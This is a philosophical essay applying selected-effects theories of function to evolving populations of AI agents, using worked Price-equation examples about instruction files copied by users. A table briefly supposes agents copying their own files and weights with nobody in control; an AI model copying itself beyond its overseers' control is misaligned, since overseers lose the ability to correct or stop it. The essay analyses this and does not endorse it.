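# Selected-effects function theory applied to evolving populations of AI agents

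## What does it mean for a trait to have a function?

In the philosophy of biology, selected-effects theory holds that a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts have many effects, but their function is to pump blood because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and breed, and so pass on the genes that build hearts. Philosophers also call this the etiological theory because it defines function by causal history. Most of them credit it to Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, who arrived at it independently in 1983 and 1984, though Justin Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, found an early form of it in papers that the French philosopher Edmond Goblot published in 1899 and 1900.

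The usual examples are organs and instincts, but the basic idea is more general. One type of thing leaves more copies than another because of something it does. AI agents may fit this description. An AI agent is a trained model combined with instructions, memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks. People copy and edit the agents that serve them well and delete others, and some agents can write and launch new ones. If this process favours certain traits, those traits might have functions in the same sense that hearts do, including functions that no designer chose. Whether they do depends on details of the theory that matter much more for software than for hearts.

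### Pumping and thumping

Hearts regularly pump blood and make noise, but biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. Usefulness does not explain the difference, since heart sounds sometimes save lives by helping doctors diagnose disease. A theory of function has to explain why pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product.

An account of function also has to make sense of failure. A heart that cannot pump is defective, but a stone that cannot pump is not. So a thing can have a function it cannot perform, and its function cannot simply be something it does. Philosophers call this the normative side of function, though they usually mean less by "normative" than the word suggests. Garson (2024) means only that a trait with a function can malfunction, and points out that much of medicine would be incoherent if traits could not.

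In a 1973 article, Larry Wright proposed that to give a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited Wright's article with redirecting the debate and read much of the later work as refinement of Wright's idea. But a heart pumps only once it exists, so it is unclear how pumping can explain why the heart exists. Wright did not mean that hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped. Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objected that he used what hearts do now to explain why they are there now, without showing how one present fact could bring about the other.

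In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins drew the more radical conclusion that functions do not explain why things are there, except in the case of artifacts. The upright part of a sundial casts a shadow that shows the time, and this function explains why the part is there because somebody put it there for that reason. Nobody put hearts in animals, and Cummins did not think that natural selection fills the gap. In his view, an organism has a given structure because its genetic plan specifies the structure, and mutations alter the plan without regard to what the structure does. Selection, he thought, can only weed out bad plans. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small sac with which freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms) expel excess water. Marine protozoans have the vacuole too, although they face the reverse problem. Cummins thought that the explanation of its presence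 must be the same in both, so the explanation could not be that it expels excess water.

For Cummins, functions explain how a larger system does what it does. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. A physiologist explains this capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts, such as the heart's capacity to pump, organised in a certain way. On Cummins's definition, the function of a part is to do F, relative to an analysis A of a system's capacity, if and only if the part can do F and A adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to the part's doing F. An assembly-line worker's function in this sense is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product, whatever else the worker can do.

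Cummins rules out the noise less firmly. Someone could analyse the body's capacity to produce a throbbing hum into the sounds of the vessels and the heart, and relative to that analysis the heart's function would be to thump. Cummins replies that such an analysis has little point, because the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole and their organisation explains almost nothing. He thinks talk of functions is more apt the more sophisticated the whole is compared with its parts, but he admits that this draws no sharp line.

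Cummins's account is well suited to explaining how a thing works. It needs no history, so it applies equally to a brain, a social institution or a device that archaeologists have dug up. But it does not handle malfunction well. Under Cummins's formula, a thing has a function only if it is able to perform it, so a heart too diseased to pump does not have the function of pumping. He knew that people say the function of a useless safety device is to prevent accidents, but he set this usage aside because it appeals to someone's intentions. Millikan pointed out that the account can also assign functions to things that have none. Clouds make rain in the water cycle, so on Cummins's account making rain can be their function. Yet clouds are not for anything, and a cloud that drifts off without raining has not malfunctioned. Karen Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, later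 argued that even the sciences that explain how bodies and brains operate, which seem to fit Cummins's notion best, do not use it as he first defined it.

In her later essay *Biofunctions*, Millikan called both her notion of function and Cummins's useful, and complained that readers kept setting one against the other. But she thought Cummins had made a mistake about selection. If selection favoured a trait for what it did, then the trait affected whether at least some ancestors survived or reproduced, and so it is one of the causes of there being descendants with the trait today. The genetic plan is also a cause, but, as she put it, nothing has a single cause. The vacuole is consistent with this reply, provided that marine protozoans inherited it from ancestors that it helped to survive or reproduce.

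### Millikan's definition, clause by clause

Selected-effects theory keeps Wright's idea that a function explains why a thing is there, but treats that explanation as historical. My heart is there because earlier hearts pumped, not because it pumps now. Millikan works out the details in two chapters of her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, and calls the result "proper function". She uses "proper" in its older sense of "one's own", from the Latin *proprius*, not as praise.

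The definition applies only to members of what she called a reproductively established family, which is roughly a group of things linked by copying. Jakob Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, explains her notion of copying with a photocopier. The marks on the copy are there because of the marks on the original, and if the original had been different, the copy would have been different in the same way. The copy reproduces the page only in its marks, since the weight of the paper does not carry over. A child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's left arm, because the child would still have been born with two arms if both parents had lost their left arms in childhood.

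Genes copy one another directly, so the genes of a lineage (a line of copies, each made from an earlier one) form a first-order family. Hearts do not copy one another, but they form what Millikan called a higher-order family, because copied genes produce them and producing hearts is a function of those genes.

Take, then, an item *m*, such as one particular heart. Suppose that it belongs to a family whose members characteristically have a feature C, such as a certain arrangement of chambers and valves. The item has F, such as pumping blood, as a direct proper function if and only if three clauses hold:

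1. **Ancestors.** Certain ancestors of *m* did F.
2. **Correlation.** Over some set of items, having C went together with doing F, partly because C directly caused those ancestors to do F. The set has to include those ancestors and also some things that lacked C.
3. **Explanation.** A legitimate explanation of why *m* exists mentions this correlation, either because it led directly to the copying of *m* or because it explains why the family multiplied.

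The ancestor clause makes function historical, since it concerns what earlier hearts did, not what this one can do. On its own, the clause is far too broad, because earlier hearts also thumped, warmed the chest and added to the body's weight.

Millikan's correlation clause requires competition. Some rivals must have lacked feature C, and hearts with C must have pumped more often or better than those without it. If every member of a population had always had C, selection would have had no differences to act on. The requirement that C cause effect F excludes coincidences, such as when a family of animals prospers because it happens to live in a valley that predators never reach.

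The noise can pass both tests. Ancestral hearts thumped, and hearts of the right build may well have thumped more loudly than their rivals because of how they were built. But the explanation clause rules thumping out, since the genes for such hearts spread because of the pumping and not because of the sound that came along with it. Following Elliott Sober, philosophers distinguish selection *for* the property that causes the copying, here pumping, from selection *of* everything that comes along with that property, including thumping.

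The explanation clause also excludes repetition that has nothing to do with purpose. Millikan noticed that the Earth's position and velocity in one year are, in her sense, reproduced in the next, since a different position in the first year would have meant a different position in the second. But the orbit has no proper function, because it repeats without having been selected over competing orbits.

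A defective heart can still have a function because the definition assigns the feature C to the family, and *m* itself may lack it. A heart with a ruined valve counts as a heart because the genes that built it belong to the right lineage and were doing, or failing to do, what such genes are for. It therefore has the function of pumping, and it is defective because it cannot pump. The theory's main advantage over Cummins's is that it separates having a function, which depends on a thing's past, from being able to perform it, which depends on the thing's present state.

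Under this definition, a thing with no history of its own can still have a proper function if a prior device with a function produced it for a purpose. Millikan called such functions derived proper functions, and they matter for anything people make.

### Neander's version

Neander's definition is shorter and narrower. The function of an organism's part is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on their genes, counting copies that relatives carry) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part. Both definitions assign the heart the same function, but they define different things.

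*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) analyses what modern biologists mean by "function". Neander held that conceptual analysis, the attempt to spell out what people mean by a term, has an important role in the philosophy of science. Millikan thinks conceptual analysis is a confused programme altogether. She offers what she calls a theoretical definition, like a chemist's definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79. Gold had that atomic number throughout the thousands of years when people talked about it without knowing this.

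A common objection to both approaches is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so "function" cannot mean "effect that natural selection favoured". Neander can answer that she is describing how biologists have used the word since Darwin. Millikan can answer that the objection works only against an analysis of the concept, and that Harvey's ignorance of selection no more undermines her theory than an ancient goldsmith's ignorance of atomic numbers undermines the chemist's account of gold. Garson sides with Millikan, and warns that philosophers of function often argue past one another because they have not said which of these projects they are pursuing.

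The difference between Neander's and Millikan's definitions matters little for biology but a lot for AI. Neander's is stated in terms of organisms, genotypes and natural selection. An AI agent has no genotype, so none of its traits can have a function in her sense, however many copies of the agent there are. Millikan framed her definition to bring out what organs have in common with tools, words, customs and animal signals, and it is stated in terms of copying and selection, without reference to biology. If traits of AI agents have selected-effects functions, they have them under a definition like Millikan's.

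The definition's wider reach leaves it more open to dispute. Millikan concedes that a theoretical definition can turn out to cover two kinds of thing where people expected one, as with jade, which is two different minerals. She claims that hearts, words and tools have functions in the same sense, but someone could accept this for hearts and dispute it for tools. The same would apply to a claim that software has functions in that sense.

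At least one version of the selected-effects account incorporates Cummins's idea. Paul Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, proposed that a trait's proper functions are the ones that a Cummins-style analysis assigns to it in explaining the fitness of ancestors. The analysis identifies what contributed to a larger capacity, and history determines which larger capacity matters. This also answers a worry that Millikan later raised about Cummins's account taken alone, which is that a system does not itself determine which of its capacities an analyst should explain. A washing machine, for example, cleans clothes, rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room.

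### Hearts and thermostats

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold. Like a heart, it has a function, which is to keep the temperature steady. It also has by-products, such as its faint click, and it can malfunction, as when it sticks. But its function seems to come from people's intentions. Engineers designed it to control the temperature, and a householder bought it for that purpose. If nobody had ever had such an intention, it would be hard to see what made it a thermostat rather than a piece of metal that bends in the cold.

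The difference is clearest in new things. Samuel Henshall's 1795 corkscrew, which Garson says was the first twist corkscrew, had the function of opening wine bottles before it or any ancestor had opened one. It had that function because Henshall thought it would work. Goblot had hoped to explain this by selection too, because an inventor weighs several ideas and picks the most promising. Garson replies that an inventor picks an idea for its expected advantage, while a gene spreads because of its actual advantage. He concludes that philosophers should stop looking for one theory that covers the functions of both organs and artifacts. Millikan still seeks a single theory, and she includes artifacts through derived functions.

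There appear to be two sources of purpose. A heart's purpose is intrinsic, meaning that one can state and explain it without citing anyone's intention for the heart. For a selected-effects theorist such as Garson, this purpose depends no more on anyone's opinion or goals than the heart's mass does. A thermostat's purpose is designer-derived, because explaining it requires citing what somebody wanted the thermostat to do.

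Calling a heart's function "intrinsic" can mislead, because the word suggests something inside the heart. On the selected-effects view, the function depends on the heart's history, so a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a heart that came together by accident would have no function. Millikan accepts this consequence, but many critics do not. The phrase "function of its own" is safer, because it means only that the function does not come from someone's intentions.

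AI agents resemble thermostats in that people make them for a purpose. Companies train the models, and people usually write the first instructions. But unlike a new corkscrew, an agent whose instructions have been copied, edited and deleted over many rounds has ancestors, some of which left more copies than others. It could in principle have both a purpose derived from its designers and a function of its own, and the two could differ.

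### What an AI agent consists of

How an agent works determines which of its parts could have ancestors. An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the instruction file, some of the agent's memory and a record of the task so far. If the model responds with a request to use a tool, such as searching the web or running code, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and gives everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or something else stops it.

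The weights are a file that a computer can copy exactly, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. Changing them takes further training, which costs much more than editing text, and for most commercial models only the developer has the weights. Everyone else can only use the model or choose a different one. Developers also withdraw old models, so weights differ in how long they last and how widely they run. But these units are few and large, and they change slowly compared with everything else in an agent.

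An instruction file, which may be no more than a page long, sets out how an agent should behave. Anyone who can read the file can copy it, change a line and start another agent from the result within a minute, and so can an agent with permission to write files and launch programs. Deleting the file is just as easy. Copying the file meets Millikan's standard as clearly as photocopying a page does, because if the original had included an instruction to ask before spending money, the copies would have included it too.

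Tools are a mixed case. An agent holds a list of the tools it may use, with a description of each and often a password or key. This list is copied with variation, as the instructions are. The search engine or mail server behind an entry is not copied, because many agents share one and a new agent gets access to the existing one.

Suppose an agent always checks its figures before reporting them. The model produces this habit afresh on each run from the weights and the instructions, much as genes build a new heart in each embryo, so the habit is not copied directly as a file is. On Millikan's scheme, it belongs to a higher-order family only if the copied items that produce it have the function of doing so. The sentence in the instruction file that causes the habit is a simpler candidate for a direct proper function, since it has ancestors of its own.

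Millikan's correlation clause also limits which traits can have direct proper functions. If all the agents in a group run on the same weights, a difference in their instruction files can explain why people copied one agent more than another, but the weights cannot. A newly written file has no direct proper function because it has no ancestors, though it has a function in Cummins's sense as soon as it contributes to what the agent can do.

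Memory, the notes and records that an agent stores during one task and reads during later ones, fits Millikan's definition least well. People can copy a memory store into a new agent, but often the new agent starts with an empty one. The agent or a clean-up routine deletes some notes and keeps others for months, perhaps because they keep proving useful. Millikan's definition is based on copying, so it gives no direct proper function to a note that is kept in this way but never copied.

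## Which kinds of selection can give a trait a function?

If an agent keeps a note because it is useful, the note seems to have been selected, even though nobody copies it. Whether the note could have a function depends on what counts as selection and whether every kind of selection can create functions.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

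1. Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population that meets Lewontin's conditions will evolve. Lewontin did not specify how offspring come to resemble their parents, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic. He also did not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share rises even though neither strain takes anything from the other. Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences can evolve, and that could include instruction files.

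Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the third condition is stricter than it needs to be. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting reproductive success. The condition only needs to require that parents pass on the trait, as Lewontin's own later wording did. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random. He also does not separate natural selection from breeders' artificial selection, because he thinks the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Both points matter for AI agents, since people edit instruction files on purpose and often choose which ones to copy. He adds, though, that selection may explain less when variation is already directed. If an editor improves a file because she can see what is wrong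 with it, her foresight explains part of the improvement.

### A population of 1,000 agents

Imagine 1,000 agents that do office work. Of these, 400 carry an instruction to offer, after each task, to save their instruction file for reuse. Some users accept and later start new agents from the saved file. Users sometimes copy the other agents too, without an offer. In one round, carriers leave an average of 1.5 copies each and the others leave 1.0, and then the users retire all the old agents.

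The 400 carriers leave 600 copies, and the 600 others also leave 600, so the carriers' share of the population rises by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how selection produces this change. Let z be 1 for an agent that carries the offer and 0 for an agent that does not, so that the average of z is the share of carriers. Let w be the number of copies that an agent leaves, and W the average of w. Let d be the average z of an agent's copies minus the agent's own z, which is zero if the copies are faithful. Then:

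change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

E is the average over all the original agents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when agents with the trait tend to leave more copies.

In the example, W is 1,200 copies divided by 1,000 agents, or 1.2. Agents without the offer contribute nothing to the average of w × z, so that average is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the covariance is 0.6 − (1.2 × 0.4) = 0.12. Dividing by 1.2 gives 0.1, which matches the count. The second term is zero because every copy of a carrier is also a carrier.

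For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, the covariance also equals p × (1 − p) × the difference in average copies between carriers and non-carriers, where p is the share of carriers. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12 again. The covariance is zero if all the agents carry the offer or none do, because p × (1 − p) is then zero, and also if carriers and non-carriers leave equally many copies on average. Selection therefore needs both variation and differing success.

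The second term accounts for heredity. Suppose that people delete the offer from a fifth of the carriers' copies. Then d is −0.2 for carriers, and the second term is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.2) / 1.2, or −0.1. Selection still favours the offer as strongly as before, but the deletions cancel the gain. As a result, 480 of the 1,200 new agents carry the offer, which is 40%, the same share as at the start.

People don't copy real agents in synchronized rounds, and the speed of copying can matter as much as the number of copies. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every two days. Individuals of both types have two offspring, but the faster type doubles every day while the slower type grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. In the same way, an agent that users copy within an hour will spread faster than one that they copy the same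 number of times after a week.

### The offer and the greeting

Now suppose that every carrier, and no other agent, also greets users in the same cheerful style, perhaps because whoever wrote the first file with the offer liked that style. The greeting then has the same covariance with copying as the offer, and its share also rises by 0.1, so Price's equation cannot separate the two traits.

An experiment can show which of two traits that spread together causes the extra copying. Suppose agents with both a greeting and an offer in their files leave 1.5 copies each. If they still leave 1.5 copies when someone deletes the greeting, but only 1.0 when someone deletes the offer, then the offer causes the extra copying and the greeting is just copied along with it. In Sober's terms, there was selection for the offer and selection of the greeting. According to selected-effects theory, the offer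 is therefore a candidate for having a function and the greeting is not, even though both spread equally fast.

Lewontin describes a similar comparison with molecules, in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to replicate strands of RNA in a test tube. When they added a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, one mutant strand doubled in 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage therefore came from resisting the chemical, not from replicating faster in general. Spiegelman's group changed the strands' surroundings, whereas the experiment with the greeting changes the agents themselves.

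A covariance can also arise by luck. Suppose the offer does nothing, and 399 of the 400 carriers leave one copy each. The other carrier's file happens to appear on a popular web page, and people copy it 201 times. The carriers again leave 600 copies, and Price's equation again gives a rise of 0.1, but the offer had nothing to do with it. According to Roloff, there is selection for a trait only if the trait is responsible for the difference in reproduction under some general explanation, and not just in an individual case.

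Even a clean experiment on the trait does not settle which of its many effects is its function. The offer might increase copying because users accept it and save the file, or because it reminds them that the agent exists and they later copy the file in some other way. Telling these apart would require keeping the offer but disabling the saving. If the carriers still left 1.5 copies, saving the file would not be the effect for which selection had favoured the offer.

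Deleting a gene can also reveal an effect that nobody was looking for. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, describes biologists who deleted a gene called Syk from mice to confirm that it was crucial to the development of B cells, which are part of the immune system. Most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels to develop. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its effect in the embryo rather than its effect in the immune system.

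All these experiments happen in the present, but a function depends on past selection. If users have changed their habits since the offer spread, deleting it today may not affect copying, even if the offer once did.

### Is copying necessary?

As Roloff explains, Millikan made copying a condition for direct proper functions partly to exclude natural cycles. Rain helps cause later rain, but one stage of the water cycle is not a copy of an earlier stage, so rain does not have the function of keeping the cycle going.

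Justin Garson thinks that the copying requirement is arbitrary. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016), he defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. A thing that has outlasted its rivals because of something it does can therefore have a function, even if it never leaves a copy. The theory recognises all the functions that the traditional theory does, and more.

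Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Roloff discusses Garson's illustration of an octopus with a nerve cell that responds to crabs. This cell connects to one cell that triggers attack and another that triggers retreat, and at first the two connections are equally strong. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain inhibits the connection that led to the attack. The other connection remains because it makes the octopus retreat, so Garson concludes that its function is to cause retreat from crabs.

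This extension looks less radical given that Millikan and several other selected-effects theorists had already counted trial-and-error learning as a source of functions. A caged animal may run, jump or pull a lever, and if pulling the lever brings food, the animal comes to pull it more often. The effects of past pulls then explain why the animal pulls the lever, just as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. If the behaviour is new to the species, its function cannot come directly from evolution. Similar questions arise about training methods that reinforce whatever a machine does to earn a reward.

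Whether learning involves copying is less clear. Millikan treats a new pull of the lever as a copy of earlier pulls. Garson finds it more natural to say that the animal retains one disposition at the expense of others. If he is right, a theorist cannot both require copying and hold that trial-and-error learning directly creates functions. Garson thinks theorists should drop the copying requirement.

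Garson's general argument is that the reasons for accepting the traditional theory support the wider theory equally well. Retention, like copying, can separate functions from accidents, explain why a trait exists and allow for malfunction. He admits that the argument would fail if there were an independent reason to prefer the traditional theory. Someone might claim, for instance, that biologists sometimes use "function" to mean only that a trait evolved by natural selection. Garson replies that it is controversial whether the traditional theory matches what biologists explicitly say.

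Without copying, selection can raise a trait's share of a population only by shrinking the population. Suppose an agent has 1,000 notes in its memory, 400 of which record where a piece of information came from. A clean-up routine keeps 300 of those and 300 of the other 600, so the share of notes with a source rises from 40% to 50%. Price's equation applies if w is 1 for a note that survives and 0 for a note that does not. The covariance between w and having a source is 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.06, and dividing by the average w of 0.6 gives 0.1, the same as for the offer. But the agent now has 300 notes with a source, down from 400.

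Roloff thinks this difference is important because selection among copies explains how a trait spread, while retention explains only why some individual is still around. Retention also preserves the whole individual with nearly all its properties, so he doubts that it selects traits at all. He concludes that at best it produces marginal cases of function. Godfrey-Smith likewise says that culling without reproduction is part of natural selection but not enough for it. Garson can agree with Godfrey-Smith, since he takes no position on how to define natural selection and claims only that retention is enough for function.

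Millikan's theory can also account for the functions of synapses. Roloff and another critic, Brandon Conley, point to her derived proper functions. On this account, evolution gave the brain a mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to successful behaviour, and each connection gets its function from that mechanism. Notes could get functions in the same way. If an engineer wrote the clean-up routine to keep useful notes, a surviving note would get its function from the routine, which would get its own function from the engineer. On Garson's theory, the note could have a function directly, because of what it did to outlast other notes. The dispute over copying therefore affects both whether the note has a function and where that function comes from.

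### Hard rocks and soft rocks

The usual objection to Garson is that his theory gives functions to rocks. The softer rocks on a beach wear away first, and eventually only the hard ones remain, because they are hard. Yet nobody thinks that the hardness is for resisting erosion, or that a hard rock has malfunctioned when it crumbles.

Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. One rock on a beach wears away at the same rate whatever happens to the others, so scattered rocks are not a population. Neander suggested a harder case, a pile in which the waves make the rocks grind against each other and the hard ones wear down the soft. Garson answered that a population also needs many interactions among its members, while a rock in a pile affects only its neighbours. The ratio of actual to possible interactions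 measures this. In a row of ten rocks where each touches only the next, 9 of 45 possible pairs interact, a ratio of 0.2.

But Roloff points out that the ratio is 1 in a pile of three rocks that all touch. Conley proposed a machine that shakes rocks in a container until they have all collided, and Peter Schulte proposed a rockfall. Garson conceded in 2024 that such cases satisfied his conditions, and he changed his definition.

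Garson's amended definition of a population builds on Schulte's suggestion that members of a population compete. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one is not competing with it, because the hard rock gains nothing and wears itself down too. Garson thought that competition also requires something to compete over. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms others in the course of helping itself, but it competes with them only if it leaves them less water. He also saw no reason to exclude cooperation, as when animals work together to keep another species away from the pool. He therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's persistence, survival or reproduction because their use of common resources affects each other's ability to use those resources. Rocks in a tumbler use no common resources in this way, so they do not form a population.

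Pierrick Bourrat asked why it would be a problem for rocks to have functions, since one could treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson answers that his definition is meant to capture what biologists are talking about when they ascribe functions, and biologists do not ascribe functions to rocks or say that rocks malfunction. A definition that includes rocks has probably picked out the wrong thing.

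Requiring copying would not remove every awkward case. Garson cites Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine that duplicates ball bearings. Smoother bearings fall into gaps in the machine more often, and the machine copies those that do, so smooth bearings come to outnumber the others. Yet it seems wrong to say that the function of their smoothness is to help them fall into gaps. Garson argues that his condition on populations helps both theories with such cases, but it may not handle the ball bearings. If there are only a few gaps, a bearing that fills one keeps others out, and the gaps look like a common resource.

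Because the amended definition applies to reproduction as well as retention, it also excludes Lewontin's bacteria, which grow in unlimited broth without affecting each other. Garson accepts this drawback. He thinks that a population needs boundaries that do not depend on where an investigator draws them, and that causal interactions among its members provide such boundaries. The 1,000 office agents may be like these bacteria. If storage is free and each user works with one agent, the carriers can multiply without affecting the others, and on Garson's definition the offer has no function. If the agents draw on the same limited budget or the same users' time, the offer can have one. Similarly, if a memory store holds only 1,000 notes, keeping one means losing another. If the store has no limit and the routine deletes each note on its own merits, the notes do not affect each other's survival,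 much like rocks scattered on a beach.

If several kinds of selection can create functions, those functions may conflict. Harriet Fagerberg objects that on Garson's theory a brain's reward system could have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson considers such conflicts an interesting consequence of his theory. He adds that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, because selection between groups can oppose selection within groups, as may happen with sexual aggression in water striders, a kind of insect.

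### How recent must the selection be?

Millikan's and Neander's definitions set no time limit on the selection that creates a function. This causes problems when a trait's role changes. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm and only later have helped them fly. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. If the original selection determined a trait's function, biologists would often have to assign functions from events they know little about, and would often get them wrong. Traits that no longer do anything useful would also keep their old functions, although biologists regard vestigial traits as the clearest examples of traits without functions.

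Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths therefore proposed that the selection must be recent. Godfrey-Smith called this the modern-history account. On his version, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained the trait, so a feather's function can be flight whatever feathers were first good for. His full definition, which Schwartz quotes, applies only to parts of "biologically real systems". Taken literally, that excludes AI agents, but one can accept his point about timing without this restriction.

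Griffiths also defined the "recent" period as one long enough that, given the mutation rate and the size of the population, a useless trait would be expected to have visibly decayed. Its length therefore depends on the supply of new variants. In a large population of agents whose users edit files every day, it might be only weeks.

Schwartz objects that a trait may obviously have a function without having been under recent selection, because there may be no variation left for selection to act on. Selection can bring this about by favouring organisms whose important traits develop reliably despite mutations. In one study of fruit flies, the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least when researchers introduced random genetic changes. Selection may also maintain a trait for reasons unrelated to its function. A mutation that makes feathers worse for flying might also cause chicks to die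 of cold before they try to fly, so selection against the mutation would have nothing to do with flight.

The same difficulty arises with the offer to save files. If the copying rates stay the same, carriers will make up about 97% of the population after ten rounds, and their share will then grow by less than one percentage point a round. Once the last agent without the offer is gone, the covariance is zero. Users may still save files because agents offer to save them, but there is no longer any selection for the offer. On a strict modern-history account, the offer would eventually lose its function because it had spread to every agent.

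Godfrey-Smith accepted a risk of this kind. He argued that if functions are supposed to explain why traits are there, a claim about a function can turn out to be false because selection did not maintain the trait. Schwartz answers that the risk is much greater when the selection must be recent, since biologists rarely have evidence that it took place and so could hardly ever be confident that an organ counts as a heart. Griffiths's version is less exposed to this risk because it also counts selection that would have happened if mutations had kept appearing at the expected rate.

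On Schwartz's own proposal, the continuing-usefulness account, a trait has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and if it has recently contributed to survival and reproduction by doing F. The offer therefore keeps its function after every agent has it, as long as it still leads users to save and reuse the file, and loses the function some time after they stop. The history of selection may be easier to check for software than for organisms. Anyone who has kept dated copies of the instruction files can see whether agents without the offer were still around last month, while biologists seldom have such records of an organism's traits.

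## Are there populations of AI agents under selection?

Selected-effects theory applies to AI agents only if they, or some of their parts, are under selection. Four processes change which agents exist. Developers train models, engineers run evolutionary searches, users and firms copy some agents and drop others, and some agents can copy themselves. The processes differ in what varies, what gets copied and who decides what counts as success.

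| Process | What varies | What gets copied | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | The weights, from one step to the next | The weights, with a small change at each step | The developer, through the data and the measure of success |
| Evolutionary search | The agents' code or instructions | The code or instructions of the chosen parents | The engineers, usually through a benchmark |
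| Copying by users and firms | Instruction files, tool lists, the choice of model | Mostly instruction files and tool lists | Many people, each for their own reasons |
| Agents copying themselves | Whatever changes the agents or accidents introduce | Any files the agent can reach, possibly including weights | Nobody, once people lose control of the copying |

In training and evolutionary search, people set the criterion and control the copying, so any selection is breeder selection, like a farmer's choice of which cows to breed from. Selection is uncontrolled when no designer sets its outcome, even if people's choices are among its causes. The offer to save instruction files could spread among the 1,000 office agents through uncontrolled selection. Each user who accepts the offer wants to reuse a good agent, but nobody is trying to fill the population with agents that make offers.

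### Training one model

To train a language model, a developer gives it text and has it assign a probability to each possible next word. The training program then calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the actual next word. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

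Suppose a model has a single weight, v, and a loss of (v − 3)². When v is 1, the loss is 4 and its slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. If each training step subtracts a tenth of the slope from the weight, the first step raises the weight to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3. The program never makes a second model with a weight of, say, 0.6, tests it and discards it.

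Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless call training a form of artificial selection. They argue that weights that reduce error tend to stay, as traits that increase fitness do, and that the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss. In their view, the crucial difference is that mutation is random, while training changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They doubt that this matters for theories that base function on selection, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

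They are probably right about randomness, which Godfrey-Smith does not require either. But training one model also differs from evolution because there is no population. If each training step is a generation, every generation contains one model with one successor. In Price's equation, w is then always 1, so the covariance term is zero. All of the change in the weight, such as the move from 1 to 1.4, comes from d, the difference between a copy and its original. By this measure, training changes a lineage without selection.

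On Millikan's definition, a function depends on what ancestors actually did, so the slope cannot take the place of rivals. It shows how slightly different versions would have scored, but those versions never existed. Garson's theory might fit better, since it does not require copying and one could treat the network's connections as a population, like synapses. But ordinary training strengthens and weakens connections without removing any, so none outlasts another. The comparison works better when developers also delete the connections that contribute least.

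Butlin's account of functions in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) does not require a population. Like Millikan, he counts learning as a source of functions, following Nicholas Shea. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to fix it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin thinks learning is different because it can build up complex adaptations and make a system reliable at bringing about results. He adds that learning itself has a function, which comes from evolution or a designer.

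Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has a function but does not pursue anything. He argues that reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals, while supervised learning can only give functions to a system's parts.

In supervised learning, the system produces an output for each input and then receives the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way, and its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its output affects what it encounters next. A system that learns to play a video game has to find moves that score nothing but lead to positions where it can score.

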